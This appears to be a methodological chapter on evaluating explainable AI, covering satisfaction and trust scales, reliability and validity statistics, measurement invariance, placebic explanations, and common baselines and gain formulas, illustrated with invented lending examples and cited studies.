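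### Satisfaction and trust scales

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced the best-known questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. People rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The first is that they understand from the explanation how the system works. The others are that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells them how to use the system, is useful to their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it. Researchers add up or average the ratings, so an applicant who gives the lender's refusal notice five 4s and three 3s averages 3.6.

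The scale has more than one version. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later account of the same work, lists seven statements and omits the one about when to trust the system. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used eight statements. Readers comparing satisfaction scores across studies should therefore check which statements people rated.

Hoffman and colleagues also published a "goodness" checklist, with nearly the same content, for researchers who did not build the system. An independent researcher may judge a refusal notice complete while the applicant finds it unsatisfying. According to *Measures for explainable AI*, the ten-item System Causability Scale mixes judgements of goodness and satisfaction. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes it as suited to systems that give several explanations in succession.

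Trust scales vary more. *Measures for explainable AI* includes one in which people rate eight statements, including that the tool's outputs are very predictable and that they are wary of the tool. Agreeing that they are wary indicates less trust, so researchers reverse that rating, turning a 5 into a 1. Another statement is that the tool works very quickly, which an explanation is unlikely to change.

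*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) points out that existing trust scales suit experts who use a system repeatedly, whereas most people open a symptom-checking app only when they feel ill. The researchers adapted the satisfaction scale into 12 questions for lay users, covering faith in the system, reliance, satisfaction and comprehension. A single total score would be hard to interpret, because someone may trust the app less as a result of understanding an explanation well.

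### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. The usual statistic for questionnaires, Cronbach's alpha, shows whether people who give one item a high rating also tend to give the other items high ratings:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how much the scores differ from person to person. Suppose four refused applicants rate three statements about the lender's notice.

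| Applicant | I understand it | It is satisfying | It has enough detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Fourth | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.00 |

The item variances add up to 2, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 2 ÷ 5), or 0.90. If the answers were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be close to 2 and alpha would be close to zero. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

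A high alpha doesn't show what the items measure. If the lender replaced the true reasons in its notice with false but well-written ones, the applicants might give the same ratings, and alpha would still be 0.90. Researchers can also raise alpha by adding items that repeat one another in different words.

When several judges rate the same explanations, researchers need to know whether the judges agree. Suppose that two loan officers each sort 100 explanations into clear and unclear, and each calls 90 of them clear. They agree on 82. That sounds high, but two officers who sorted at random in the same proportions would also be expected to agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

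kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Average ratings can hide disagreement. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif asked experts to rate explanations of automatic control systems, such as those that heat and cool greenhouses. Clarity averaged 3.43 out of 5. That average could come from experts who all chose 3 or 4, or from experts split between 2 and 5.

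Agreement between judges matters most when they are assessing a property of the explanation, such as its accuracy. Applicants don't have to agree about how satisfied they are, and if they disagree, the lender may have more than one audience.

### Validity

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. Hoffman and colleagues began with content validity, which concerns whether the items cover the right subject. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine candidate statements was essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The content validity ratio converts such votes into a number between −1 and 1:

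content validity ratio = (favourable votes − half the judges) ÷ half the judges

If 28 of 35 judges are favourable, the ratio is (28 − 17.5) ÷ 17.5, or 0.60. The average ratio was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the threshold of 0.50 that Hoffman and colleagues cite. They counted "useful" votes as favourable, although the standard method counts only "essential" ones. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many judges found it confusing. They reported an alpha of 0.86.

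Next, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of technologies such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence shows only that researchers consider the items relevant and that people probably give lower ratings to obviously poor explanations. They did not show that people with higher scores understand a system better.

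Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger check on the most widely used trust scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, seven about trust and five about distrust, rated from 1 to 7. The researchers showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one system performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot, for instance, answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust scores were much higher for the systems that performed well. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

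The answers did not fit the original assumption that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Treating them as two separate scales raised one measure of fit, which should reach 0.95, from 0.887 to 0.952. Another, which should be below 0.06, fell from 0.157 to 0.103, which is still too high. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, which is strong, but people could still feel both.

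A single average can't distinguish people who both trust and distrust a model from people who are neutral about it. One loan officer rates every statement 4. Another trusts the model on routine applications but distrusts it on unusual ones, so she averages 5 on the trust items and 5.4 on the distrust items. After the researcher reverses the distrust ratings, both officers average exactly 4 overall. Yet the second officer's mixed attitude is probably the better one for a model that is usually right and sometimes badly wrong.

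Rewording a questionnaire can undo its validation. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify trust questionnaires, and note that researchers rarely check the modified versions. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) did check its Italian translation of the System Causability Scale, and dropped one item and reworded three others based on experts' votes.

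Questionnaires with different names may also measure much the same thing. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people rated explanations of a system that identifies fake reviews. The scales for satisfaction, trust, understandability and three other qualities were each reliable (alphas from 0.71 to 0.88), but the answers were too closely related to show that the scales measured different things. The researchers kept the scales separate because earlier work treats the concepts as distinct. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) also found that satisfaction rose and fell with ratings of trust, completeness, consistency and feasibility. If people who like an explanation rate it highly on everything, gains in satisfaction, trust and understanding within one study may be a single gain measured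 three times.

Ratings sometimes correlate with performance. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people's combined score for perceived transparency, usability and simulatability correlated with how well they performed. Researchers have to establish this link for each questionnaire and cannot infer it from a high Cronbach's alpha.

### Seven charts with and without text

Language models can now describe a chart in writing for people who struggle to read it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether these written descriptions change how people rate the model that the chart explains. In August 2026 they showed 128 people recruited online seven explanation charts, including SHAP, LIME and a heatmap of a circuit board. Each person saw all seven twice, once with the charts alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol beside them, in random order.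 After each chart they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

| | Chart alone | Chart and text | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

The gains were modest, but both ratings rose for all seven charts. For one chart, the rise in trust could have been due to chance. Only 75 people passed every attention and honesty check, but their results were similar, and so were those of an earlier group of 63 who read text by an older model, GPT-4o.

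Along with a description of the circuit-board heatmap, people read that such heatmaps had made inspectors more accurate, a result from the Siemens factory experiment. Perceived understanding rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points. Reading that a tool works well could raise people's trust in it even if they learned nothing about the chart.

Truss and colleagues also found that trust tended to rise among people whose perceived understanding rose. Statistically, this link accounts for 0.24 of the 0.26-point gain in trust. They acknowledge that the link doesn't establish cause. People rated both at the same time, so a generally good impression of the text could have raised both ratings.

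People with the least exposure to explanation tools gained most, as the paper's summary reports, but only on one of its two measures of experience. The table shows how much the gain changed with each step up in how often people said they used the technology.

| More frequent use of | Change in understanding gain | Change in trust gain |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation tools | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| AI in everyday life | +0.16 | +0.19 |

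People who often used explanation tools gained less from the text, and people who often used AI gained more. After a correction for the number of tests, all four effects remained statistically significant except the effect of everyday AI use on understanding. The gain in trust was also larger among people with more education.

The smaller gains among users of explanation tools may come partly from the rating scale. These people rated their understanding higher overall, and someone who already answers 4 can rise by only one point. They may also have known how to read the charts. Trust rose less among people who seldom used AI, so the text did not benefit newcomers most on that measure. Frequent AI users may be more willing to believe fluent text from a language model, but the study did not test this.

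The measure of exposure is doubtful. About 59% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for a general online sample that excluded people with doctorates. Some may have counted any chatbot that gives reasons for its answers. A short chart-reading test would have shown which participants needed the text.

### Ten novices and ten experts

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) compared machine learning novices and experts directly. They added three explanation techniques to DashAI, free software for training models without programming. Two techniques describe the model as a whole, and the third, a version of SHAP, explains single predictions. Ten novices and ten experts used all three, then filled in the satisfaction scale and parts of a trust questionnaire.

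Novices gave higher satisfaction ratings, while experts were more critical of whether the explanations were detailed and complete enough. The difference in ratings was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.082). The researchers split participants at the median score and tested whether novices were more likely to be in the upper half. This method treats someone just above the median the same as someone who gave top marks throughout.

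With 20 people, the result also depends on very few of them. If seven novices and three experts were in the upper half, for example, this kind of analysis would give p = 0.08. If one novice and one expert swapped halves, it would give p = 0.37. The study is a reason to look for a difference between novices and experts in a larger sample, but not good evidence that one exists.

The trust results are weaker still. Alpha for the trust questions was 0.60, perhaps because they covered different things, including a person's general readiness to trust machines. Abarca and colleagues write that explanations improved confidence and perceived predictability, but every participant saw explanations, so the study had no comparison group without them.

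Which audience gives higher ratings varies between studies. In Truss and colleagues' study, people with more experience of explanation tools reported better understanding. In the mushroom study, computer science students found the explanations more understandable than other students did. Experts may have rated DashAI lower because they needed the explanations to diagnose faults, which is harder than getting a general idea of the model.

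### The illusion of understanding

People can feel that they understand a system until they have to use that understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* summarises an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people saw explanations of an AI system's individual predictions, rated their own understanding, and then lowered their ratings after taking a test of it.

An explanation of one case can easily create this illusion. A borrower whose SHAP chart shows that high income added 0.35 to her score may think she now knows how much high income adds to anyone's score, although the amount depends on the person's debts.

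In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the age at which someone should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. Everyone saw the correct answer after each of ten practice cases. One group of 63 saw only the answer. A second also saw an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person in the long run. A third also saw an actionable explanation, for example that this person has a long lifespan and should claim later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then took a test without explanations.

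People who read actionable explanations chose ages that were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who read empty explanations and 2.87 for those who read none. The actionable group's advantage was statistically significant over the empty-explanation group but not over the group with no explanation, although it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either.

Satisfaction with the AI agent was the same in the two groups that received explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers conclude that satisfaction cannot replace a test. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because only one of the three statements about satisfaction mentioned the agent's explanations, while the other two were about enjoying the agent. Three other statements, about whether the explanations had helped, were closer to Hoffman and colleagues'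 scale. The actionable explanations scored somewhat higher on these, but the study could not establish that the two groups differed or that they were equal.

People who did better on the test also rated the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between ratings and error was −0.32). They answered the questionnaire after seeing their results, so some may have rated the explanations higher because they scored well, or lower because they scored badly. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for ratings before and after the test. The drop in ratings, as in Chromik and colleagues' experiment, then roughly measures the illusion.

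People's answers about a particular ability seem to be better evidence of that ability than their answers about trust, though they can't replace a test. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item scale of how well people feel they can predict a system. In a study of 200 people and a text sentiment classifier, people who felt better able to predict the model were better at it, while people who trusted it more were worse. But explanations changed how well people felt they could predict the model without changing the number of correct predictions, and making the model more random reduced correct predictions without reducing that feeling.

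### Why satisfaction still matters

Satisfaction arguably matters whether or not it reflects understanding, because dissatisfied users may stop using a system, and then even an accurate explanation can't help them. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct test of an explained system may be how easily its intended users can be persuaded to adopt it. They recall that doctors refused to accept the diagnoses of early medical programs on faith, which led developers to build the first systems that explained themselves.

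Schuff and colleagues draw a comparison with a study of teaching, in which students learned more in classes with active exercises than in lectures but felt they had learned less, probably because they mistook the extra effort for failure. If the researchers had not asked students how much they felt they had learned, they would have missed a reason students might resist the better method.

The argument is sound for adoption, but it applies less clearly to contesting a decision. An applicant who is wrongly satisfied may accept a mistaken refusal that a dissatisfied applicant might have asked to have reviewed. A lender that chose its notices by satisfaction alone might therefore choose the ones that best discourage complaints. To guard against this, researchers can combine each person's rating with a test result. Suppose two groups of 100 refused applicants receive different notices, say whether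 they understand the reason for the refusal, and then try to name it.

| | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| Feel they understand, and are right | 45 | 50 |
| Feel they understand, but are wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Feel unsure, but are right | 10 | 5 |
| Feel unsure, and are wrong | 20 | 35 |

Seventy people feel that they understand the first notice, compared with 60 for the second. The test scores are equal, at 55. But the first notice leaves 25 people confident and mistaken, compared with ten for the second. The average ratings and test scores would not show this difference. The second notice is probably the safer choice, because people who know they are confused have a reason to ask for help.

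### Whether a 4 means the same to everyone

Comparing the ratings of novices and experts involves a further assumption, that both groups use the questionnaire in the same way. Measurement invariance holds when people with the same underlying satisfaction tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test it with a model of how people answer each item:

answer = starting point + loading × underlying satisfaction + error

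The starting point reflects how readily a group agrees with the statement in general. The loading is how much the answer rises when satisfaction rises by one point.

Suppose a novice and a machine learning expert are equally satisfied with the lender's chart, at 4 on the underlying scale. For the statement that the chart has enough detail, both groups have a loading of 0.8, but the starting point is 0.8 for novices and −0.2 for experts. The novice therefore answers 4 (0.8 + 3.2) and the expert answers 3 (−0.2 + 3.2). If the same happens with the statement that the chart seems complete, and the other six items work the same way for both groups, the expert's average on the satisfaction scale will be 0.25 points lower even though she is just as satisfied. Experts in the DashAI study were most critical of detail and completeness, so part of the gap in that study could have arisen this way.

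To test invariance, researchers fit the model to both groups at once and require more and more of it to be equal.

| Step | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How satisfaction relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the starting points | Average scores |
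| Strict | Also the amount of error | Averages, with equally precise items |

If a new requirement makes the model fit the data noticeably worse, the questionnaire fails at that step. A common rule allows the comparative fit index, a measure of fit, to fall by no more than 0.01.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) applies these steps to a scale of trust in AI. Men and women used the scale alike, with changes in fit below 0.005. Between nationalities, the loadings were equal, but some items had different intercepts. The researchers let those intercepts differ and required only the rest to be equal. This partial invariance allows a cautious comparison between nationalities, based on the items that work alike.

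The studies that compare levels of expertise have not shown that their questions measure the same thing in each group, a property called invariance. Abarca and colleagues had far too few participants to test it. Scharowski and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of 20 people for every quantity the statistical model has to estimate. For eight items, each with a loading and an error variance, that comes to at least 320 people per group. Truss and colleagues could not have tested invariance with any number of participants, because they used a single statement for each rating and had no others to check it against. People who use explanation tools every week may mean something different by "understanding how a model works" from people who have never seen a SHAP chart. The mycologists who called explanations understandable without working out what the model was doing probably also understood the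 question differently.

Most researchers can't recruit 320 machine learning experts or 320 dermatologists, but they can still compare changes within each group. If text raises novices' ratings from 4.0 to 4.4 and experts' ratings from 3.0 to 3.4, both groups gain 0.4, and their different starting points don't affect the comparison. This works only if the loadings are equal and nobody is too close to the top of the scale. Researchers can also publish the results for each item, which would show whether a gap comes from two statements or from all eight. Before the study, they can ask a few people from each audience to explain aloud what each statement means to them, as Schuff and colleagues did in interviews while developing their scale. A few interviews can't establish invariance, but they may reveal that novices take "complete" to mean that the chart has no blank spaces, while experts take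 it to mean that every interaction between inputs appears.

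## What a common baseline is and how to score against it

A comparison baseline is a condition that shows how each audience scores without the technique being tested, such as when people predict the model's decisions with no explanation. Researchers need this score to compare improvements within each audience. The baseline is common when researchers compare every technique with the same condition, using the same test cases and scoring rule. Without a common baseline, a technique may look better than others only because its developers compared it with something worse.

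### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on feature attribution often use "baseline" to mean the reference input, which is the value a program substitutes for an input when it "removes" that input. For a photograph, it might be a black pixel, a local average or random noise. The SHAP chart for the invented lender used an applicant with none of the three advantages as its reference input. Unlike a comparison baseline, which is an alternative with its own score, a reference input is a setting inside a calculation.

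The choice of reference input can change which attribution technique scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 techniques on an image-recognition network, using over 2,000 photographs. They scored each technique with Deletion, which replaces the most important pixels step by step with values from the reference input and adds up the model's scores, so a lower total is better. When they changed the reference input, the ranking of the techniques changed.

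The same thing happens in a simple model. Suppose a model's score is 3a + b, and the case has a = 1 and b = 4. The Gradient × Input technique multiplies each input by its weight, which gives 3 for a and 4 for b, so it ranks b first. Saliency uses only the weights, 3 and 1, so it ranks a first.

| Reference input | Deletion total for Gradient × Input | Deletion total for Saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 + 0 = **3** | 4 + 0 = 4 |
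| Half a unit below the actual value | 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 | 5.5 + 5 = **10.5** |

Gradient × Input wins with the first reference input and Saliency with the second, although the model and both explanations are the same.

Picard and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input and three other techniques always get the best Deletion score on a linear model when the reference input is zero. They also state that Saliency and SmoothGrad are best when the program adds random noise between 0 and 1. The proof of this second claim appears to have a sign error, since adding positive noise raises the inputs and would give Saliency's ordering the worst score. The result holds if the program subtracts the noise, which is roughly the method in the second row of the table. The error doesn't affect the experiment on photographs.

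No reference input is clearly the right one. Picard and colleagues want one that removes information without producing an image unlike anything the model learned from, but the existing options they tested produced stranger images as they removed more information. Filling the gap with realistic scenery can fail to remove the information at all. If a model recognises huskies by the snow, replacing that snow with more snow removes nothing. Picard and colleagues propose an image calculated separately for each model so that it produces almost no activity in the layer before the output. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar to the model, but researchers who compare techniques should still repeat the ranking with several reference inputs and distrust a lead that appears with only one.

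### What each comparison condition isolates

| Comparison baseline | What a higher score than this shows | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, or always giving the commonest answer | People or programs used some information about the case | Both |
| Person without the model | The model and explanation together help | People |
| Prediction without an explanation | Adding an explanation helps, for whatever reason | People |
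| Non-informative explanation | The content of the explanation helps | People |
| Random attribution | The attributions contain information about the model | Mainly computed indicators |
| Raw data only | The explanation adds something to the cases and outputs | Both |
| Simple transparent model | Explaining the complex model beats using one that needs no explanation | Both |
| Human explanation | The technique does better than a competent person | People |

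Developers can report very different gains from the same result, depending on which baseline they choose. In the earlier reliance example, loan officers made 76 correct decisions out of 100 with the model's advice and 80 when they also saw an explanation. Suppose officers without the model make 70 correct decisions, and officers who see the advice with an empty explanation make 79. Officers with the explained model then score 10 points higher than officers without the model. Six of those points come from the advice, three from having something that looks like an explanation, and one from the explanation's content.

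The baseline, meaning the score someone can get without understanding the model, is often higher than it seems. If seven of ten test applicants get the loan, someone who always answers "approve" scores 70%. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) recommend calculating the baseline before recruiting participants, along with the best score a perfectly rational decision-maker could get from the available information. If the two scores are close, no explanation can help much. In their example of deciding whether to order a biopsy, making full use of the patient's information raised the expected score about 0.12 above the baseline, an increase of roughly a quarter.

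Comparing people who use an AI with unaided people measures the effect of expecting help as well as the effect of the advice. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) reports an experiment in which people performed better and responded faster when they believed that an AI was helping them, although the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect poor results. This baseline suits claims about a whole system but is a poor choice for claims about its explanations.

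The raw-data baseline tests whether people or programs could have learned as much from examples of the model's behaviour as from explanations. Hase and Bansal used it with people, who studied 16 cases and outputs before they saw any explanations. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) built a computed version in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turn an explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to each input, then measure how well this predictor reproduces the model's output on new cases. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect reproduction and 0 for doing only as well as always guessing the average output.

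Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects draw curves of how the prediction changes with one input. SHAP and LIME explain single cases, so the researchers first had to smooth their attributions into a curve for each input. To check that the smoothing alone didn't account for the results, they applied it directly to the model's outputs, without any explanation. The table shows the results on 13 real datasets after they also fitted a weight to each curve.

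| Source of the curves | R² |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence plots | 0.805 |
| Model's outputs, no explanation | 0.781 |
| LIME | 0.762 |

The control did better than LIME on this score, although Selbæk and Hammer write that it lost to every explanation technique. SHAP scored 0.823, which was 0.042 above the control, so a reader who saw only SHAP's score would greatly overestimate its contribution. The researchers also compare the explanations with simple models fitted to the data. For example, if a lender's simple points system were as accurate as its complex model, and officers predicted the points system's decisions better, the lender would have little reason to explain the complex model.

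When machine explanations help people little, comparing them with human explanations can show whether the technique or the task is at fault. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people, helped by a model, judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Three kinds of machine explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Explanations written by experts also had almost no effect on accuracy, so the machine explanations' small effects are weak evidence against the techniques. The researchers' calculations also indicate that none of the explanations offered much useful information beyond what people had already used.

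### Explanations with no content

People sometimes respond to the mere presence of a reason. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her copy five pages first. About 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said she had to make copies, which didn't explain why she should go first.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. They asked 30 people to use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations and ten saw real ones, for example that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate her nutritional needs. The other ten saw placebic explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

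In a study by Eiband and colleagues, trust ratings were similar for real and placebic explanations. On most questions, ratings were lower without an explanation. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each explanation group chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did. Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies use a placebic explanation as a baseline, because otherwise researchers could mistake an effect of seeing any explanation for an effect of its content.

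The advice is sound, but the study supports it only weakly. With ten people per group, a split of four to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time. One of the placebic texts also promised that the user would "reach the best result" by following the recommendation, which alone may have persuaded people. A better control would omit this promise. All the participants had information technology backgrounds, so the study provides no evidence about non-technical users.

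Poor explanations can also lead people to rely on a model less or underestimate its accuracy. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI's prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

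If a non-informative explanation used as a control confuses people, it makes a real explanation look better than it is. Suppose non-technical users predict the loan model correctly 66% of the time with no explanation, 55% with a chart of shuffled bars and 66% with a real chart. Users are 11 percentage points more accurate with the real chart than with the shuffled one, but only because the shuffled chart lowered their accuracy. A study with enough participants should therefore include a group with a non-informative explanation and a group with none.

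*Beyond Satisfaction* reports a pension experiment that included both empty explanations and no explanation. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, found the two equivalent within half a year of error in choosing the age to claim. However, useful explanations reduced that error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation. Because the margin was wider than this benefit, the test can't show that the empty explanations were neutral for practical purposes.

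The researchers distinguish empty explanations from random or false ones, which they consider generally unsuitable as a baseline. For a loan refusal, an empty explanation might be "The model used all the details in the application." A chart with shuffled bars misrepresents the model, so people may learn something false from it. An empty sentence is a fair control for a written explanation, but a chart needs a control that looks like a chart, or the comparison will also measure the effect of having a picture. Colin and colleagues dealt with this by using heatmaps calculated from the photograph alone.

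Random explanations can also be surprisingly effective. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy over no explanation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Words highlighted at random | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

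LIME appears to add 10 points over no explanation and three over random highlighting. The intervals for LIME and random highlighting overlap, so the three-point difference may be due to chance. Highlighting may have made people read more carefully, regardless of which words were marked.

### Testing whether a metric can recognise a real explanation

Scoring a random attribution also tests the indicator itself. If random numbers score as well as a real explanation on a computed indicator, that indicator's scores are no evidence that an explanation describes the model accurately.

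Selbæk and Hammer tested this by shuffling each explanation's curves. For example, if a curve showed a small effect at an income of £20,000 and a large one at £60,000, shuffling might swap them, so the effects would stay the same size but be matched to the wrong incomes. Their own measure passed the test. Without fitted weights, SHAP's score fell from 0.798 to −0.416 and LIME's from 0.540 to −0.218. Among established indicators, they report that infidelity did not detect the shuffling, and that shuffled explanations scored better than intact ones on complexity and sparseness, which describe only how an explanation spreads importance across the inputs.

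The size of the fall in score is a poor way to compare techniques. LIME's score fell less than SHAP's partly because its curves were flatter, and a wrong curve lowers the score less when it is nearly flat. Every technique should have the same baseline, such as always guessing the model's average output, which scores zero here.

Random numbers can also look stable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that one set of random numbers, reused for every case and model, meets three of the paper's four requirements for a reliable explanation, including stability.

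Some tests randomise a model's internal numbers and check whether the explanation changes. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), an explanation made of random numbers, drawn afresh each time, ranked artificially well on this kind of test because it always changed. Heatmaps that only traced the edges in the picture did badly, as they should. The random baseline therefore has to suit the test. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, uses fresh random numbers for tests of stability and fixed ones for tests that randomise the model, so that the baseline does as badly as possible on each.

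*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test with deliberately misleading explanations. The researchers used credit and criminal-justice models that discriminated by sex or race and had been modified to hide this from SHAP or LIME. In each of ten comparisons, an indicator had to score explanations that named the protected characteristic above those that named an irrelevant input. One established indicator, which changes the supposedly important inputs and measures how much the output changes, failed three times. Another, which changes the supposedly unimportant inputs, failed seven times. The researchers' own indicator, which finds real cases that resemble the one being explained on the most important inputs and checks whether the model gave them the same output, passed all ten. The models were built to fool techniques that alter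 inputs, so the two established indicators would probably fail less often on ordinary models.

A random baseline also gives meaning to scores that have no natural zero. Rawal and colleagues note that an uninformative explanation gets about 0.5 on their indicator but about 0 on one of the established ones, so the meaning of a 0.5 depends on the indicator. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) measured whether the inputs that SHAP and LIME ranked highest were the ones that moved the prediction most. The rank correlations were 0.63 and 0.71 on housing data and 0.29 and 0.31 on wine data, compared with about zero for random attributions. The wine results are clearly better than random, but a developer may still find them too low to be useful.

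### Three ways to calculate the gain

Researchers also need a formula for how far a technique improves on the baseline. Below, p is the share of correct predictions with the technique and p₀ is the share with the baseline.

difference = p − p₀

ratio = p ÷ p₀

normalised gain = (p − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

The normalised gain is the share of the baseline's errors that the technique removes. Cohen's kappa has the same form, with chance agreement as the baseline.

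Suppose the lender tests two techniques, S and T, on non-technical users and machine learning experts. (The numbers are invented.) Everyone predicts the model's decisions for the same new applicants. With a non-informative explanation, non-technical users are right 62% of the time and experts 75%.

| Audience and technique | Baseline | With technique | Difference | Ratio | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
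| Non-technical users, S | 62% | 66% | 4 points | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| Non-technical users, T | 62% | 72% | 10 points | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Experts, S | 75% | 87% | 12 points | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Experts, T | 75% | 80% | 5 points | 1.07 | 0.20 |

T is better for non-technical users and S is better for experts. All three formulas give this result. Within one audience, they always rank the two techniques the same way, because both techniques have the same baseline and the one with more correct answers scores higher.

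The formulas can give different results when researchers compare gains across audiences. By ratio, T helps non-technical users about as much as S helps experts, since 72 ÷ 62 and 87 ÷ 75 both round to 1.16. By normalised gain, S helps experts nearly twice as much, because it removes 12 of their 25 baseline errors per 100 predictions (48%), while T removes 10 of non-technical users' 38 (26%).

The ratio also depends on whether researchers count right or wrong answers. T and S tie when they count right answers, but T cuts non-technical users' errors to 74% of the baseline, while S cuts experts' errors to 52%. A ratio of right answers favours audiences that start low, because the highest possible ratio is 2.5 for someone who starts at 40% and 1.25 for someone who starts at 80%. Colin and colleagues' Utility score is a ratio of this kind, so it is safer for ranking techniques within a task than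 for comparing tasks with different starting points.

Normalised gain is usually the better choice for comparing audiences, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%. If experts start at 95%, one extra correct answer in a hundred raises the gain by 0.20. The gain can also fall far below zero. For example, a drop from 90% to 70% gives −2. Researchers should therefore always report p and p₀ alongside it.

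The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. This is reasonable when people predict a fixed model's output from all its inputs, but nobody can always predict which borrowers will repay. The best attainable score should then replace the 1 in the formula. Guo and colleagues show how to estimate it. If officers improve from 76% to 80% and the best attainable score is 90%, the gain is 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29, compared with 0.17 if the ceiling were 100%.

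### One condition but two starting points

The two audiences can share a baseline condition, but they need separate baseline scores. If the lender used the non-technical users' 62% for everyone, technique T would appear to raise experts' scores by 18 points instead of five, because the gain would include what experts could already do without it. If the lender used the average of the two baselines, 68.5%, technique S would appear to lower non-technical users' scores, although their 66% with it was four points above their own baseline.

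It is better to give experts and non-technical users the same mixture of easy and hard cases, with enough hard ones that experts don't start near the top. The separate baselines then account for the difference in starting points. If experts got harder questions so that both groups started at the same level, a difference between the groups could come from the questions.

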